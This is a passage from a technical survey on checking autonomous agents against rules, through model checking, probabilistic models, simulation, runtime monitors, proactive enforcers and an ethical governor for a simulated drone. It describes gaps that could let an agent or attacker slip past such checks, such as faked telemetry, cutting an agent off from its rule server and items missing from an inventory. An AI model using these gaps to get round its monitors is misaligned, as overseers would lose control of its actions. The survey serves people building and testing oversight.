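An urgent rule change can't wait until every agent has received it. If the change makes a prohibition stricter, each agent can apply it on arrival. If it loosens a prohibition, the agents can keep to the old rule until all have confirmed the new one. In both cases, an agent that has received the change does nothing that either version forbids, as with the merged contracts of David and colleagues. Duties are harder to combine. If the old rule requires an agent to keep a compromised server online for investigators and the new one requires it to disconnect the server, no action satisfies both, so the company has to set a single moment for the switch.

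An agent that has lost its connection won't receive the change. The company can limit the risk by letting each copy of the rules expire, say after 2 minutes without renewal, and forbidding restricted actions until the agent has fetched a new copy. No agent with a working clock can then start a restricted action under the old rules more than 2 minutes after the change. But an attacker who cuts the agent off from the rule server can then stop it from isolating db-4, even if the manager has approved.

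## Proving compliance before deployment

An agent can contain every kind of check described so far and still break R1 because of a programming mistake. Its programmers may have checked for an approval in one plan but forgotten to in another, or put the check one step too early. Ordinary testing can miss such mistakes because it covers only the situations that somebody thought of. A model-checking tool compares every possible run of a finite program with a logical property, and either proves the property or returns a run that violates it.

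### Running the agent in every possible way

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe Agent Java PathFinder, a model checker for BDI agents. It extends Java PathFinder, which checks ordinary Java programs. In outline, it works like this:

1. The tool runs the agent one turn of the reasoning cycle at a time, inside a model of its surroundings.
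2. Where events could go more than one way, for example because a message may or may not arrive, it saves the state and follows one branch.
3. After each turn it tests the property.
4. When a run ends or returns to a state the tool has already met, the tool goes back to the last saved state and follows another branch.
5. It stops when it finds a violation or no branches remain.

Some properties, such as "the agent eventually stops the leak", concern a whole run. For each one, the tool builds a small state machine that recognises runs where the property fails, and advances it alongside the agent.

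Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that the tool checks the code the agent will run in operation. Nobody has to write a separate model of the agent, which might differ from the real one.

An engineer states properties with five operators, where *ag* is the agent and *f* is a simple statement:

| Operator | True when |
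|---|---|
| B(ag, f) | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, as its programming language defines this |
| G(ag, f) | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| I(ag, f) | *f* is one of the agent's goals, and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| A(ag, f) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and *ag* took it |
| P(f) | *f* is true in the environment |

I, "intends", is narrower than the everyday word. When the server agent adopts the goal of stopping a leak, G(ag, stop_leak) becomes true, but I(ag, stop_leak) becomes true only when the agent selects a plan for that goal. If the plan is to isolate db-4, the agent still doesn't "intend" the isolation, because isolating is an action inside the plan and not a goal. A company that wants to forbid the intention to isolate a server would have to make isolation a separate goal for the agent.

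Engineers combine these operators with "not", "or" and the temporal operators from which □ ("at every moment from now on") and ◇ ("at some moment from now on") can be derived. They can't nest operators such as "believes", so they can't write the property "the agent believes that the manager believes db-4 is leaking". They also can't express clock time in the language.

### R1 as a property

For one server, R1 could look like this (an illustration, as before):

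```
always:  if    A(ag, isolate(db4))
         then  B(ag, approved(db4))  or  not B(ag, production(db4))
```

The company needs one copy for each server, because the language has no variables that range over servers. "Approved" means an approval is in force now. The tool can't count ten minutes, so the engineer lets the approval end at any moment. This makes the check stricter, because a proof then covers approvals whether they last one turn of the cycle or a hundred.

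Suppose the engineer has added "approved" to the context condition of plan B, the plan for isolating a server, and has put no other test in the plan. The tool would find a run like this one:

| Turn | News | What the agent does | Believes db-4 is approved | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | db-4 is leaking; isolation is approved | chooses plan B | yes | holds |
| 2 | the manager withdraws the approval | saves the logs | no | holds |
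| 3 | none | isolates db-4 | no | fails |

The engineer repairs the plan by testing for the approval immediately before the isolation, and runs the tool again. It returns another violation. This time the agent isolates db-4 with a valid approval, the approval ends one turn later, and the agent has done nothing else in the meantime. Isolation is still "the last action that changed the environment", so the property fails although the agent has kept R1. The mistake is now in the formula. Writing *iso* for A(ag, isolate(db4)) and *ok* for the condition after "then", the engineer could replace it with:

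```
always:  if  not iso and not ok,  then  not iso  until ok (or forever)
```

In words, if db-4's isolation is neither the latest action nor allowed, it must not become the latest action until it is allowed. The revised formula still catches the run in the table and accepts the harmless one. But it would miss an agent that receives a withdrawal and isolates the server within a single turn, because the tool tests properties only at the end of a turn. An engineer might keep the original formula as well and check its alarms by hand.

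R2 is harder to state because it has a deadline. "Whenever the agent believes there is a leak, it will eventually believe that the leak has stopped" would accept an agent that takes three hours. The engineer can again use the statement "late" for the deadline, but if the tool may make "late" true at any moment, it will do so immediately and report a violation. The engineer therefore has to assume a minimum number of turns before "late" becomes true, and someone has to justify that number by measuring how long a turn takes.

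Even without a deadline, no agent can guarantee that a leak stops, because its commands may keep failing. But the tool can prove that the agent tries to stop it. Dennis and colleagues proved a similar property for a robot that lifts rubble off people. They could not prove that the robot would ever believe a person was free, but they proved that once it believes it has located someone, it will eventually either intend to free that person or believe that it has done so. The corresponding property for R2 is that whenever the agent believes there is a leak, it will eventually either intend to stop the leak or believe that the leak has stopped.

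### What the agent believes, and what happens

A safety proof usually aims to show □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens. To prove this for the server agent, an engineer would have to model the network, the firewall, the duty manager and the customers. Dennis and colleagues instead aim to prove □B¬bad, which they read as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". They want to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice that it believes to be unsafe. Similarly, they replace ◇good ("something good eventually happens") with ◇B good ("the agent eventually believes that it has happened").

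Read strictly, □B¬bad demands slightly more than their paraphrase, since the agent must always believe that nothing bad is happening. The two are equivalent for an agent that treats every missing belief as false, but if the agent can also record "unknown", they differ and the company would have to decide which requirement it wants. For example, an agent that isolates a server whose role it doesn't know never believes that it is breaking R1, but it doesn't believe that it is complying with R1 either.

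The change makes the proof much more manageable, because the tool examines the agent's finite set of choices instead of their countless effects in the world. It also matches how people judge human operators. If a technician isolates a server because of a convincing but forged approval, most managers would say the technician followed the rule and the approval system failed. Dennis and colleagues consider their approach especially useful for checking whether an agent makes the decisions a human operator would make with the same information.

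The tool still needs a substitute for the real world. Dennis and colleagues read the program that turns sensor data into beliefs and list every belief it can produce. Each time the agent receives beliefs during the check, the tool tries every possible selection from this list. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether db-4 is leaking, in production, approved and reachable, give 2⁴ = 16 selections each time. If the agent receives beliefs five times, there are 16⁵, or about a million, possible histories, though many of them lead to states that the tool has already examined.

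Some of these histories are unrealistic. In a study of cruise control, the tool included cases in which the driver braked and accelerated at the same time. Proofs remain valid, because a property that holds for all inputs also holds for the realistic ones. The unrealistic cases can cause false alarms, although Dennis and colleagues point out that a broken sensor could report both at once.

One simplification can instead cause a check to miss cases. The satellite study described below treated reasoning as instantaneous and let the inputs change only when the agent acted. A check of the server agent under the same assumptions would leave out the case where the manager withdraws an approval while the agent is choosing a plan.

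The proof doesn't rule out violations caused by false beliefs. Suppose db-9, the spare server, took over customer traffic ten seconds ago and the agent hasn't yet been informed. The agent isolates db-9 and customers lose their connection, but the property still holds because the agent doesn't believe that db-9 is in production. If B were replaced with P, so that the property referred to the environment, the proof would fail. The tool would find a run in which the facts change just after the agent's last reading, as it would for any agent whose information arrives with a delay.

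### Joining the proof to the world

To reach a conclusion about real servers, Dennis and colleagues combine the result with a separate claim about the agent's surroundings. If the agent satisfies φ, the surroundings satisfy ψ, and φ and ψ together imply ξ, then the whole system satisfies ξ. For a production server:

- φ, from the model checker: the agent isolates the server only if it believes that an approval is in force.
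- ψ, from an analysis of the telemetry: whenever the agent believes this, it is true.
- ξ, the conclusion: the agent isolates the server only if an approval is in force.

This is called assume-guarantee reasoning, and its advantage is that ψ is explicit. In a model of the whole system, the same assumption might appear only in the code that simulates the network, where a manager reading the result would never see it.

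For the server agent, ψ is false as stated, because an isolation can take effect up to 45 seconds after the reading on which the agent based it. The company can defend the claim that the approval was in force at that reading, but this weakens the conclusion to "the agent isolates a production server only if an approval was in force at some point in the previous 45 seconds". Some companies would accept that. Others would need to shorten the delay, since more model checking can't strengthen the guarantee.

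The method also works for several agents. In Dennis and colleagues' example, one robot searches for people and another lifts the rubble. The researchers showed that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found someone, and that the lifter, once it receives such a message, eventually believes that the person is free. Assuming that messages arrive, they deduced that whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter eventually believes that person is free. The tool checks one robot at a time, so it does not have to explore every combination of the robots' states.

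Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, do something similar for all the software modules of a robot. Each module has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, and a set of inference rules combines these contracts into properties of the whole robot. The engineers can verify a planner by proof and an image classifier by testing, whichever suits the module. They pay for this flexibility with a weaker conclusion, because a guarantee that rests on tests is only as good as the tests. (A company can also have its assumptions monitored while the system runs.)

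### Satellites, cars and aircraft

The most detailed trial of belief-relative proofs concerns satellites that fly in formation. Each satellite has three thrusters with two fuel lines apiece, and an agent that can switch lines when one bursts. The engineers had written this agent without verification in mind and had already tested it in simulation and on a physical test rig. In the simulations, a "gremlin" program caused hardware failures at chosen moments.

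Model checking still uncovered situations that the agent had no plan for. In one, a thruster reported a fault again after the agent had repaired it. In another, news of a broken thruster arrived after the agent had already aborted the manoeuvre. Dennis and colleagues added plans for these cases. Both cases depend on information arriving at an awkward moment, which also makes R1 difficult.

The checks ran on a dual-core laptop. All the properties concern what the agent believes:

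| Agent and situation | Property | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite, no failures | it reaches its position, if its plans work | 33 | 10 s |
| satellite, one thruster can break | it reaches its position, if its plans and repairs work | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| satellite, all three thrusters can break | it reaches its position or believes that a thruster is broken | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
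| leader of four satellites, one formation | the four form a line, if each responds | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| leader, changing formations | the four go from a square to a line, if each responds | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

Allowing all three thrusters to break increased the checking time from ten seconds to more than an hour. The property in that row is weak, because it allows the satellite to end up out of position. The team could not check the stronger property from the row above for three thrusters in a reasonable time. They also left out malicious agents and corrupted messages, which a company defending its servers against an intruder would almost certainly need to include.

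The cruise-control study shows how to reuse an existing proof. Loos and colleagues had used a theorem prover to show that cars do not collide if they keep a safe distance, which depends on their speeds, braking power and reaction time. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also had goals, such as driving at the speed limit, and followed the British rule of keeping to the left-hand lane except to overtake. They then proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe, and changes lane only when it believes that doing so is safe. The older proof covers the physics, and the new one shows that the agent's extra goals don't interfere with it. Dennis and colleagues don't report how large this verification was or how long it took.

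Matt Webster and colleagues checked an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft against a small part of the UK's Rules of the Air, which were written for human pilots. Under these rules, for example, two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. An organisation's rules of engagement are likewise written for people, and an engineer must then turn them into formulas.

### Agents that reason about their organisation

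In these studies the rules exist only in the properties being checked, and the agents have no record of them. Jensen (2015), in *Model Checking AORTA*, checked agents that have such a record. AORTA is a component that gives an agent a second store of beliefs, about its organisation's roles, objectives and obligations. On each cycle AORTA works out which obligations have become active, been met or been violated, lists the agent's options (such as taking on a role or delegating an objective), and acts on at most one.

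Jensen added two operators to the property language. Org(ag, f) is true when *f* is in the agent's beliefs about the organisation, and Opt(ag, f) is true when *f* is among the options it has generated. The example has two agents, Alice and Bob, who write a scientific paper together as editor and writer. One of the properties is

□(Org(alice, obl(alice, editor, wabs, fdv)) → ◇B(alice, wabs))

which means that whenever Alice has a duty as editor to write the abstract before the first draft is complete, she will eventually believe that she has written it.

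The example has 251 states, and the largest property, which combines most of the others, took 13 minutes 10 seconds to check. The false property that Alice becomes a writer failed after 11 states and 40 seconds. The agents' tasks were trivial, since Alice "writes" the abstract just by adding the belief that she has done so. The study therefore tests how the agents coordinate, but provides little evidence about whether they could carry out a difficult duty.

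The formula above also doesn't test the deadline, because "eventually" would be satisfied even if Alice finished the abstract a year after the draft. AORTA records a violation when a deadline passes, so a company could check that no such record ever appears. For R2 this would be □¬Org(ag, viol(ag, guard, stop_leak)), where "guard" is an invented name for the agent's role. As with "late", the proof would need an assumption about how soon the deadline can arrive.

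An agent's beliefs about the rules can be wrong. If the company shortens R1's approval period and the agent never receives the change, a property written with Org checks the agent against the old rule. Jensen contrasts AORTA with earlier work by Dennis, Tinnemeier and Meyer, who built a language for organisations with norms into the same framework. Their system can verify properties of both the organisation and the agents, while AORTA's properties are all about agents. A company would need the earlier kind of system to check whether its own process for issuing approvals can deadlock.

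### A model of the language

Agent Java PathFinder checks a particular program running on a particular interpreter. If the interpreter doesn't follow the definition of the BDI language, the behaviour checked may differ from what the definition requires. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling and Verifying BDI Agents with Bigraphs*, start from the language's definition instead.

A bigraph is a diagram of items that can be nested inside one another and joined by links. Rewriting rules turn one diagram into the next. Archibald and colleagues represent an agent's beliefs, desires, intentions and plans as four regions of a bigraph. They translate the definition of CAN, a BDI language with failure recovery and parallel steps, into rewriting rules, and prove that for every step CAN allows, a finite sequence of rewriting steps has the same result.

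In one of their examples, a drone analyses dust and takes photographs at the same time, and both tasks need storage space. The model showed that the mission can fail because nothing in the drone's plans ensures that it sends off its dust results, which frees storage, before it saves the photographs. The models of their four examples had between 239 and 856 states and took 7 to 80 seconds to build. Checking a property then took less than a tenth of a second.

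The work also exposed a gap in CAN. An agent deletes an intention that has ended in the same way whether it succeeded or failed, so a check that "the intention to stop the leak is gone" would pass even if the agent had given up. Archibald and colleagues got round this by looking at the intention just before its deletion. But intentions in CAN have no names, so when there are two, the one that ended cannot be identified from the model. They therefore could not verify the version of the drone that pursues its two tasks as separate intentions. Verifying the server agent requires this kind of check, because its backup can delay or block its isolation.

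### Putting a probability on a breach

The proofs so far show whether a rule holds under stated assumptions, but a company may also want to know how often R1 will fail when telemetry is late. Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018), in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*, designed a simplified BDI agent that a program can translate into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The designer adds the probability of each percept, as well as each action's probability of success and average duration in reasoning cycles.

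If no two plans share a triggering condition, the result is a Markov chain, in which every next state has a fixed probability. If some plans do, the model does not specify which one the agent chooses, and the result is a Markov decision process. PRISM then computes the lowest and highest probability over all the ways the agent might choose.

Their example is an unmanned boat that searches for mines, with ten plans:

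| Model | States | Time to build | Time to check | Probability of completing the mission within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov decision process | 270,268 | 38.1 s | 1.9 s | at least 0.6357 |
| Markov chain | 157,072 | 38.1 s | 2.1 s | 0.6389 |

These models are far larger than the satellite ones but took less than a minute, partly because PRISM works on a compact model, whereas Agent Java PathFinder executes the real program one instruction at a time. Izzo and colleagues also simplified the agent, for instance by treating goals as a kind of belief.

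The 64% depends on numbers that the designers chose. For example, the model assumes a 0.5 probability of a rough sea and a 0.6 probability that, when the boat waits for instructions, its operators tell it to continue rather than abort. Better estimates would change the result even if the agent stayed the same.

For R1, a probabilistic model could include both the server's real role and the agent's belief about it, so it could cover the false beliefs that a belief-relative proof misses. With the rates used earlier for db-9, there is a 1.4% chance that the server has gone into production within 45 seconds of the last reading. If the agent isolates such a spare server ten times, each time relying on a 45-second-old reading, the chance of at least one real breach is 1 − 0.986¹⁰, or about 13%, even though the agent's proof of □B¬bad would remain valid throughout.

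### Testing in simulation

Simulation tests a sample of runs and proves nothing about the rest, but it can include details that would overwhelm a model checker, such as network delays and hundreds of servers. The usual obstacle is that BDI programs don't run unchanged in simulators, so developers often maintain two versions of the agent, and a test of one may not apply to the other.

Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues built a prototype that runs the same agent code in a simulator and in deployment (*Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, 2026). In a discrete-event simulation, time jumps from one event to the next, and developers can repeat a run exactly, which helps them find the cause of a failure.

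Baiardi and colleagues found that simulation results depend on what counts as one event. If a whole turn of the reasoning cycle is a single event, nothing can happen between the agent reading its sensors and acting. The simulation would then never test how a server agent responds if the manager withdraws an approval in that gap. It can test this if sensing, deliberating and acting are separate events. Their test with several simulated drones shows how a poor choice of event can produce misleading results. Even with a good choice, the agent will behave the same way in deployment only as far as the model of its environment is accurate.

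For R1, the four methods compare like this:

| Method | What it examines | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Java PathFinder | the agent's own code, with every combination of the chosen inputs | the agent never isolates a production server unless it believes it has approval | false beliefs |
| Bigraphs | the agent's plans under the definition of the language | the same, for any interpreter that follows the definition | faults in the interpreter |
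| PRISM | a simplified agent and its surroundings, with probabilities | how likely a real breach is | errors in the probabilities |
| Simulation | the agent's own code in a modelled world | what happens in the runs tried, including their timing | runs that nobody tried |

### Too many states

The number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the system. In 2011, Dennis and colleagues measured this by adding agents one at a time to simulated auctions and to a simple system for allocating tasks. They also compared their tool with older ones on two robots that clear rubbish from a five-by-five grid:

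| Tool | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Spin, after translating the agents into its own language | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| earlier system based on Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
| Agent Java PathFinder | 23,655 | 9 hours |

Spin checked about 5,000 states per second, while Agent Java PathFinder needed more than a second for each. Faster computers reduce the time per state but don't slow the growth in the number of states. If a company has 200 servers and the agent stores two yes-or-no facts about each, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations, a number with 121 digits.

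The engineer therefore has to leave things out of the proof. One way is to check a single server and argue that the agent treats all servers alike. This is sound as long as the plans for one server can't affect another, but they can if two servers share a network switch. Another way is to restrict the inputs, as Dennis and colleagues did when they let only one thruster break. They list the allowed inputs next to each result, so readers can see what the proof leaves out.

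It may also help to use Agent Java PathFinder only to generate a model and have a faster checker analyse it, as Dennis and colleagues have tried. A theorem prover can sometimes prove a property for systems of every size at once. Luckcuck and colleagues describe an earlier inspection rover whose route planner a model checker could not handle on grids larger than four by four. A proof by another method covered any grid, but only for a more abstract version of the planner.

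### A correct proof of the wrong rule

The tool only checks the formula, so an error in the formula can produce a valid proof of something the company doesn't want. The first version of R1 above was too strict and raised alarms about lawful isolations. A formula that is too permissive is worse because it raises no alarm. For example, "not B(ag, production(db4))" is true if db4 is missing from the inventory, so the formula permits its isolation. Writing "B(ag, spare(db4))" instead would require the agent to believe that db4 is a spare before isolating it.

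A property can also hold trivially, as R1 does for an agent that has no plan for isolating anything. To rule this out, the engineer can submit the property "the agent never isolates db-4", which should fail. The tool then returns a run in which the agent isolates db-4, and the duty manager can compare that run with what R1 was supposed to allow. The engineer can also remove the approval test from a plan and confirm that the tool reports a violation.

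People who can't read the formulas should be able to check them too. Luckcuck and colleagues (2022) suggest translating properties back into ordinary language, so that those who set the requirements can compare the translation with what they asked for. They also propose a "dry run", in which an inspector gives the agent an instruction it ought to refuse and asks why it can't carry it out. In their example, a robot in a nuclear store explains that the requested position is too close to a waste drum. A duty manager could similarly ask the server agent why it can't isolate db-4 now. An answer that didn't mention an approval could reveal a misunderstanding, but a handful of such questions can't show that the formula is right in every case.

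### Changes after the proof

A proof applies to one version of the agent. Suppose a programmer later adds plan C, which stops a leak by shutting down the switch that db-4 shares with three other servers. The old proof doesn't cover this plan, and the old property may not either, because it mentions only the action "isolate". Each proof therefore needs a record of the exact program, property and inputs it covers, and the company should refuse to deploy a version that has no matching record.

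How much of a proof must be repeated after a change depends on what changed. In Jensen's example, the tool took about ten minutes to generate the complete set of states. It could then check most properties in a fraction of a second and the largest in 16 seconds. If the company only rewords a property, it can reuse the states. A new plan changes the states, so the tool has to generate them again. When several agents work together, assume-guarantee reasoning means that only the changed agent needs a new proof, as long as it still meets the guarantees that the other agents' proofs rely on.

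This is practical for an agent that changes once a month, but not for one that acquires new plans while running. Dennis and colleagues leave guarantees for such agents to future work, and suggest that an agent might one day use these techniques itself to check a new plan before adopting it. PRISM's speed makes this more feasible. If a model of the server agent took 38 seconds to build, as the boat's did, the agent could test a new plan well within R2's fifteen minutes, although only against a simplified model of itself.

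The company can also reduce what it has to prove by routing every isolation through a single goal, as in the method of Winikoff and colleagues. The engineer can then verify the plans for that goal once, for any sequence of requests, and new plans can use the goal in any order without affecting the proof. The proof would still not cover Plan C, which takes servers offline without using the goal.

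## Checking actions while the agent runs

A proof of R1 doesn't cover plans that programmers add later, such as plan C with its shared network switch. The company can still catch mistakes in these plans with a *runtime monitor*, a separate program that compares the agent's actions with a formal rule while the agent works. Unlike the proof, a monitor covers only the current run, but it doesn't depend on the agent's plans, so the company can keep using it when the plans change.

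### From events to a verdict

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sets out a typical monitoring loop:

1. The monitor receives an event and adds it to the history.
2. It evaluates the formula for each rule on the history so far.
3. If the history violates a rule, the monitor pauses the agent, undoes the action or escalates to a person.
4. If the verdict is inconclusive, the monitor advances a watchdog counter for that rule and waits for the next event.

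This loop reacts to events that have already happened. To prevent a breach, the monitor must receive the agent's request before the action takes effect. Ferrando's *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) therefore separates "decision events", which hold an operation until the monitor responds, from "observation events", which only report it.

Runtime monitors commonly use three verdicts, which *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) credits to Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. A formula is *violated* if no later event can make it true, *satisfied* if no later event can make it false, and *undecided* otherwise.

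The server agent's two rules could look like this (still an illustration, with times in minutes):

```
R1:  ALWAYS ( isolate(S) and production(S)
              ->  not withdraw(S)  SINCE[0,10]  approve(S) )
R2:  ALWAYS ( detect(S)  ->  EVENTUALLY[0,15] stopped(S) )
```

The SINCE part means the manager approved isolating S in the last 10 minutes and hasn't withdrawn the approval since. The EVENTUALLY part means the leak stops within 15 minutes. This notation is a form of metric first-order temporal logic. Unlike the property language of Agent Java PathFinder, it has clock times, and it has variables, so one formula covers all the servers.

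Here is a short run, in which isolation takes 2 minutes:

| Time | Event | R1, for this request | R2, for this leak | Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | agent detects a leak on db-4 | | undecided | records it |
| 14:02 | agent requests isolation | violated if it goes ahead | undecided | blocks |
| 14:03 | manager approves | | undecided | records it |
| 14:08 | manager withdraws the approval | | undecided | records it |
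| 14:09 | agent requests isolation | violated if it goes ahead | undecided | blocks |
| 14:11 | manager approves again | | undecided | records it |
| 14:12 | agent requests isolation | satisfied | undecided | permits |
| 14:14 | leak stops | | satisfied | records it |

A simpler formula that required only an approval in the last 10 minutes would have permitted the request at 14:09. If the manager had not approved again, R2 would have stayed undecided until 14:15 and then been violated.

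The R1 column shows the verdict on one request. The verdict on the whole R1 formula can never become "satisfied", because the agent could still break the rule later. It stays "undecided" until the first breach and is "violated" from then on.

This permanence can cause trouble if a monitor treats a blocked attempt as a breach. Ferrando points out that such a monitor would correctly record the attempt at 14:02 but then reject the lawful request at 14:12. The alternative is a gate that checks only the current request, given the actions that took effect, while a separate log keeps the failed attempts. Resetting the monitor after each rejection isn't safe, because the reset could erase the record of the withdrawal at 14:08.

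Time windows also need care. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* that a single action often changes several facts at once. If a monitor that counts steps records each fact as a separate step, its time windows become inaccurate without any error message. Variable deadlines are also difficult because the time bounds in this logic are constants. If R2 gave the agent less time for a larger leak, the formula above could not express that rule. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) handles a similar rule by calculating the deadline when the triggering event occurs and storing it with the event, so the monitor only has to compare two times.

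### Blocking is enough for R1 but not for R2

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. Essentially, a breach has to happen at an identifiable moment, so that the mechanism can stop the program just before it. R1 fits because the breach is the agent's own action.

R2 also has an identifiable moment of breach, 14:15. But what breaks the rule is the passing of time, and a monitor can't block that. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, refined Schneider's account by separating the actions that a mechanism can control from those it can only observe. A further distinction is between blocking an event and causing one:

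| Event | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| the agent isolates db-4 | yes | only with its own access to the network |
| a page to the duty manager | yes | yes |
| the manager's approval | no | no |
| the clock reaches 14:15 | no | no |

Enforcing R2 requires a *proactive enforcer*, which can act when the agent doesn't. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents one called EnfGuard, which can issue commands at each clock tick as well as in response to the agent's actions. The enforcer in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) inserts a required event just in time if the system hasn't produced it.

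"Just in time" for R2 is well before 14:15. If isolation takes at most 2 minutes and the enforcer checks the situation every 30 seconds, then

latest safe start = 14:15:00 − 2:00 − 0:30 = 14:12:30

From this time on, the enforcer should start the isolation at its next check if the leak is still going. It must also page the manager by 14:07:30 if a reply can take 5 minutes.

But if the company applies R1 to every program that acts for the agent, the rule also covers isolation by the enforcer. The enforcer can guarantee that the manager is paged, but not that the manager replies. If the manager doesn't reply, the enforcer has to leave db-4 online and let the agent break R2. No improvement to the monitor can fix this unless the rules also change. The company could add the exception under which R1 lapses when a leak has lasted 12 minutes without a reply. Isolation would then be allowed from 14:12,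 and the enforcer could keep both rules, provided that isolation works and takes no more than 2 minutes.

An enforcer with network access also adds a risk, because it gives the company a second program that can take a customer database offline. If the enforcer relies on the same telemetry as the agent, a faked leak will mislead both.

Engineers sometimes avoid the problem by turning an obligation into a prohibition, but the prohibition may not serve the rule's purpose. Kekatos and colleagues monitor a simulated agent that organises medical evacuations, whose rules include evacuating urgent casualties within an hour. Their formula forbids launching an aircraft for an urgent casualty unless someone reported the casualty in the last 60 minutes. A monitor can enforce this by blocking late launches, but blocking a launch after 61 minutes doesn't help the casualty. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge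 that their system can't yet express a duty such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility.

### The ethical governor

In 2009, Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology demonstrated an early system of this kind, an "ethical governor" that used actual rules of engagement for a simulated armed drone. It sits between the drone's controller and its weapons and examines every lethal action the controller proposes. Dennis and Fisher (2018) write in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that it is generally credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine.

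The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission, and the rules of engagement for the current mission in a short-term memory. Each rule is either a prohibition or an obligation, and has a human-readable description, a marker that shows whether it is active, and a logical condition. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the drone has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

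When the controller proposes an attack, the governor works through these steps:

1. It turns sensor data and mission information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone".
2. If the drone hasn't identified the target with enough certainty, the governor blocks the attack.
3. If the condition of any active prohibition is true, it blocks the attack and reports which rule was the reason.
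4. If no active obligation requires the attack, it blocks the attack.
5. Otherwise it searches for a weapon and a release position that break no prohibition and keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings within a limit. The limit depends on the military importance of the target. If the search finds nothing, the governor blocks the attack.

This test is stricter than R1 because it requires a positive reason to attack as well as the absence of a prohibition. But the obligations work only as conditions for permission. If the controller never proposes an attack, the governor has nothing to examine, so it can't make the drone carry out an obligation. Dennis and Fisher observe that most of the systems they surveyed are reactive in this way, and contrast these systems with a robot from the Bristol Robotics Lab that leaves its own task to intercept a person heading for danger.

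The published demonstrations cover two scenarios. In the first, enemy soldiers are attending a funeral inside a zone where the drone may attack. The controller proposes an attack, and the governor blocks it because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In the second, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejects a release position from which the bomb would damage the hospital, and chooses one that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The limits on acceptable harm allow this, but the designers describe those limits as purely hypothetical.

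As Dennis and Fisher note, the governor had correct information from the start in both scenarios. Its designers called accurate target identification a major assumption of their research. The scenarios therefore show that the logic can produce the intended answers, but not how often a real drone would break a rule.

The assumption matters a lot for the prohibitions. Uncertainty about the target makes the governor block an attack, but a landmark that the sensors miss can lead it to allow one. If the governor has no information that the soldiers are in a cemetery, it treats the prohibition's condition as false and the attack can go ahead. The server agent has the same weakness when db-4 is missing from the inventory of production servers.

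### Do monitors give the right verdicts?

A monitor is a program, so it can contain mistakes. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* notes that most monitors in use are unverified. A common test is to give two independently written monitors the same histories and compare their verdicts, as two studies from October 2026 did.

Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents. It may repair a system only if someone approved the repair within the last six steps and the agent saved a checkpoint within the last three. It also must not publish reports that contain secrets. Ferrando checked these rules with Reelay, an existing monitoring tool, and compared its verdicts with those of a separate Python program. The test covered all 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, drawn from six kinds of event, and the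 two programs agreed on all 5,910 verdicts.

Those four-step sequences are too short to test whether an approval is too old, because nothing in them is more than three steps old. Ferrando tested the age limits separately, with approvals one to eight steps old and checkpoints one to five steps old. In all 35 cases, Reelay permitted the repair exactly when both were recent enough. These ages are counted in steps, so enforcing R1's ten-minute limit would need a monitor that works with clock times.

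Kekatos and colleagues compared their own monitor for time-related rules with MonPoly, an established tool for metric first-order temporal logic. They used 18 medical-evacuation traces, half of them attacks designed to make the agent break a rule. Both monitors reported violations at the same six of 32 points in time. A third tool, DejaVu, found only five. It missed the late launch because the version they used couldn't express time limits.

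A third study, by Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, covers data-protection law. Their monitor, C-Trace, checks four principles of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR):

- *Consent:* a person must have agreed before the agent uses their data for marketing, for instance.
- *Purpose limitation:* the agent may use data only for purposes that the company has declared.
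- *Data minimisation:* each action may use only the kinds of data that its purpose requires.
- *Erasure:* once a person's data has been erased, the agent may not disclose it.

All four depend on what the agent does or on what happened earlier, so C-Trace can enforce them by blocking actions. It can't verify that the company has deleted anything.

| Rules | Monitors compared | Histories | Disagreements |
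|---|---|---|---|
| incident response | Reelay and a Python program | 1,554 short sequences | 0 |
| medical evacuation | the study's own monitor and MonPoly | 18 traces | 0 |
| data protection | C-Trace and MonPoly | 400 traces | 0 |
| data protection | C-Trace and Rego, a policy language | 720 traces | 0 |

Agreement like this is good evidence that the programmers translated the formulas into code correctly, at least for the situations in the histories. In the medical study, two of the six formulas concern launches without clearance or authorisation. No trace contained such a launch, so the test gives no evidence that either monitor would catch one.

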